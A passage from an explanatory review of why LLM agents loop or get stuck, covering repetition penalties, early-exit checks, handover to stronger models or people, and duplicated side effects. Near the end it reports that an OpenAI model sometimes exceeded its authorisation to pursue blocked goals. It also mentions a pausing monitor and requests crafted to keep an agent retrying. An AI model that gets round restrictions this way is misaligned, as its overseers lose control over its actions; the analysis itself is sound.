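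The paper also compares its fully trained agent with one trained by GiGPO, another reinforcement-learning method. In one comparison, 45.3% of the GiGPO agent's actions in ALFWorld were repetitive, against 11.5% for the agent with the penalty. In a later comparison, only 16.7% of the GiGPO agent's steps had repeated observations, against 8.7% for the agent with the penalty. The two comparisons define repetition slightly differently, but the GiGPO agent's runs also averaged 32 steps in the first and 15 in the second, so the larger difference may reflect a weak baseline. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the penalty hardly changed repetition (43.3% against 40.8%).

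This approach needs a full round of training, and the penalty may discourage good behaviour in other environments, such as polling a slow job. On a command line, many commands print nothing when they succeed, so the rule would penalise every successful silent command after the first. DeLoop avoids the problem with silent commands because it requires the call to match as well as the result. Dupty and colleagues note that larger models may have fewer of these failures to begin with.

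### Giving up early

Training requires access to the model's weights, but a developer without that access can still limit how many steps a stuck agent wastes. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested two ways to end a run early. In one, the prompt lets the agent exit when it has finished or can't make further progress. In the other, the same model separately reads the history after every step and answers yes or no to whether the run should end.

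They measured the waste in a run as the number of steps after the agent last completed a new subgoal:

redundant steps = total steps − step at which the last subgoal was completed

An agent that finishes its task has no redundant steps. If it instead completes three of four subgoals by step 25 and then searches until step 40 without completing the fourth, it has 15 redundant steps. Stopping at step 25 would have been ideal, but it is clear only in hindsight that the fourth subgoal was out of reach.

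The table compares runs with and without the separate check. The models are from 2024, and each run had a limit of 40 steps.

| Model | Environment | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | ALFWorld | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 23.1% → 20.9% | 33.4 → 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ALFWorld | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ScienceWorld | 34.4% → 27.8% | 31.4 → 17.4 |
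| Mistral-24B | ScienceWorld | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BabyAI (a grid world) | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 |

Lu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minor, which is true of only some of these rows. In BabyAI, Llama-3.1-8B gave up on so many solvable tasks that its success rate fell by 25 percentage points.

One reason may be that the check runs after every step, which gives it many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a healthy run, a 20-step run has only a 36% chance of passing every check. Requiring the agent to confirm the exit as well should reduce these errors. With that requirement, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.4% of the BabyAI tasks, slightly more than without any exit, but it took 25.1 steps per task, so the exit saved hardly any steps.

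Whether early exit is worthwhile depends on how the saved steps will be used. Llama-3.1-8B completed about 15 BabyAI tasks per 1,000 steps without early exit and 24 with it. A developer with far more tasks than computing time to run them might accept early exit because the agent can move on to easier tasks, but a user who needs one particular task done would not.

When an agent that has to return an answer gets stuck, submitting one may be better than simply stopping. DeLoop's version of Qwen3-8B often submitted an answer where it would otherwise have looped, and it solved as many tasks as before. Claude Haiku 4.5 also got many questions right when Zhang and colleagues made it stop searching and answer. Submitting an answer doesn't help with a task like putting a clean mug on a table, which the agent has either done or not done.

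### Handing the task over

A stuck agent can pass its task to another model instead of abandoning it. Lu and colleagues had Mistral-24B start each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and used the separate check to decide when it should give up. Llama-3.1-70B then took over for the rest of the 40 steps. They report that this improved the success rate by more than 10% over Mistral-24B working alone with the same limit.

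The stronger model finished about 15 of the tasks it took over. Mistral-24B had failed to finish seven of these alone in 40 steps. But the stronger model also failed two tasks that Mistral-24B had solved without a handover. The net gain was five tasks out of 134, or under 4 percentage points, so differences between runs may explain part of the reported improvement.

A handover requires running the stronger model. Llama-3.1-70B solved 76.1% of these tasks when it ran alone from the start, so a developer who cares only about success should use it throughout. A handover makes sense if the weaker model is much cheaper and can solve most tasks itself. The check must also happen early enough to leave the stronger model some steps.

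Changing models may not help if the new one continues from the old one's history. In the goal-drift tests by Menon and colleagues, most of the newer models failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. An overseer like Nexus keeps its own record of the task, which is meant to prevent it from inheriting a false premise from another model's history.

A person may know things that neither model does, such as that the configuration file no longer exists. Lu and colleagues mention handing over to a person but didn't test it. Asking for help takes the person's time and makes the agent wait, sometimes when no help was needed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long session and alert the user. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

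### Repeated and unauthorised actions

A repeated search wastes only computation, but other repeated actions change things outside the agent. Hou and colleagues list repeated external side effects among the dangers of loops without a reliable limit. The agents they consider can write files, update databases, run code and open support tickets. Someone without access to an agent's code may still be able to trigger such a loop by sending the agent a request or document that keeps it retrying.

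Some methods that reduce looping would miss these cases. Suppose an agent opens the same support ticket five times, and the ticket system returns a new number each time. Because every observation is new, the exact-repeat rule doesn't count any of these calls as looping, and the penalty on repeated observations doesn't apply. A blocker that compares only the calls would stop the duplicates, but it would also stop an agent with a good reason to place the same order twice. For actions like these, it is safer to give each request an identifier so that the receiving system can recognise and discard duplicates.

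An agent can also do harm by trying new ways to reach a goal that a restriction has blocked. OpenAI reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that one of its models sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do in pursuit of blocked goals.

OpenAI doesn't call this fixation, so the term is an interpretation. It has some support, because the agent kept pursuing a subgoal after it had met a good reason to drop it. But that reason was a restriction on what the agent was allowed to do, not evidence that it couldn't succeed. An agent that finds a way round a restriction is getting closer to its aim, so it isn't stuck.

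The earlier calculation for the configuration file shows why the distinction matters. It subtracted one point for each step but nothing for exceeding the agent's permissions. If an agent weighs its options this way, estimating its chances more accurately won't stop it from bypassing a restriction, and may even make it more likely to do so.
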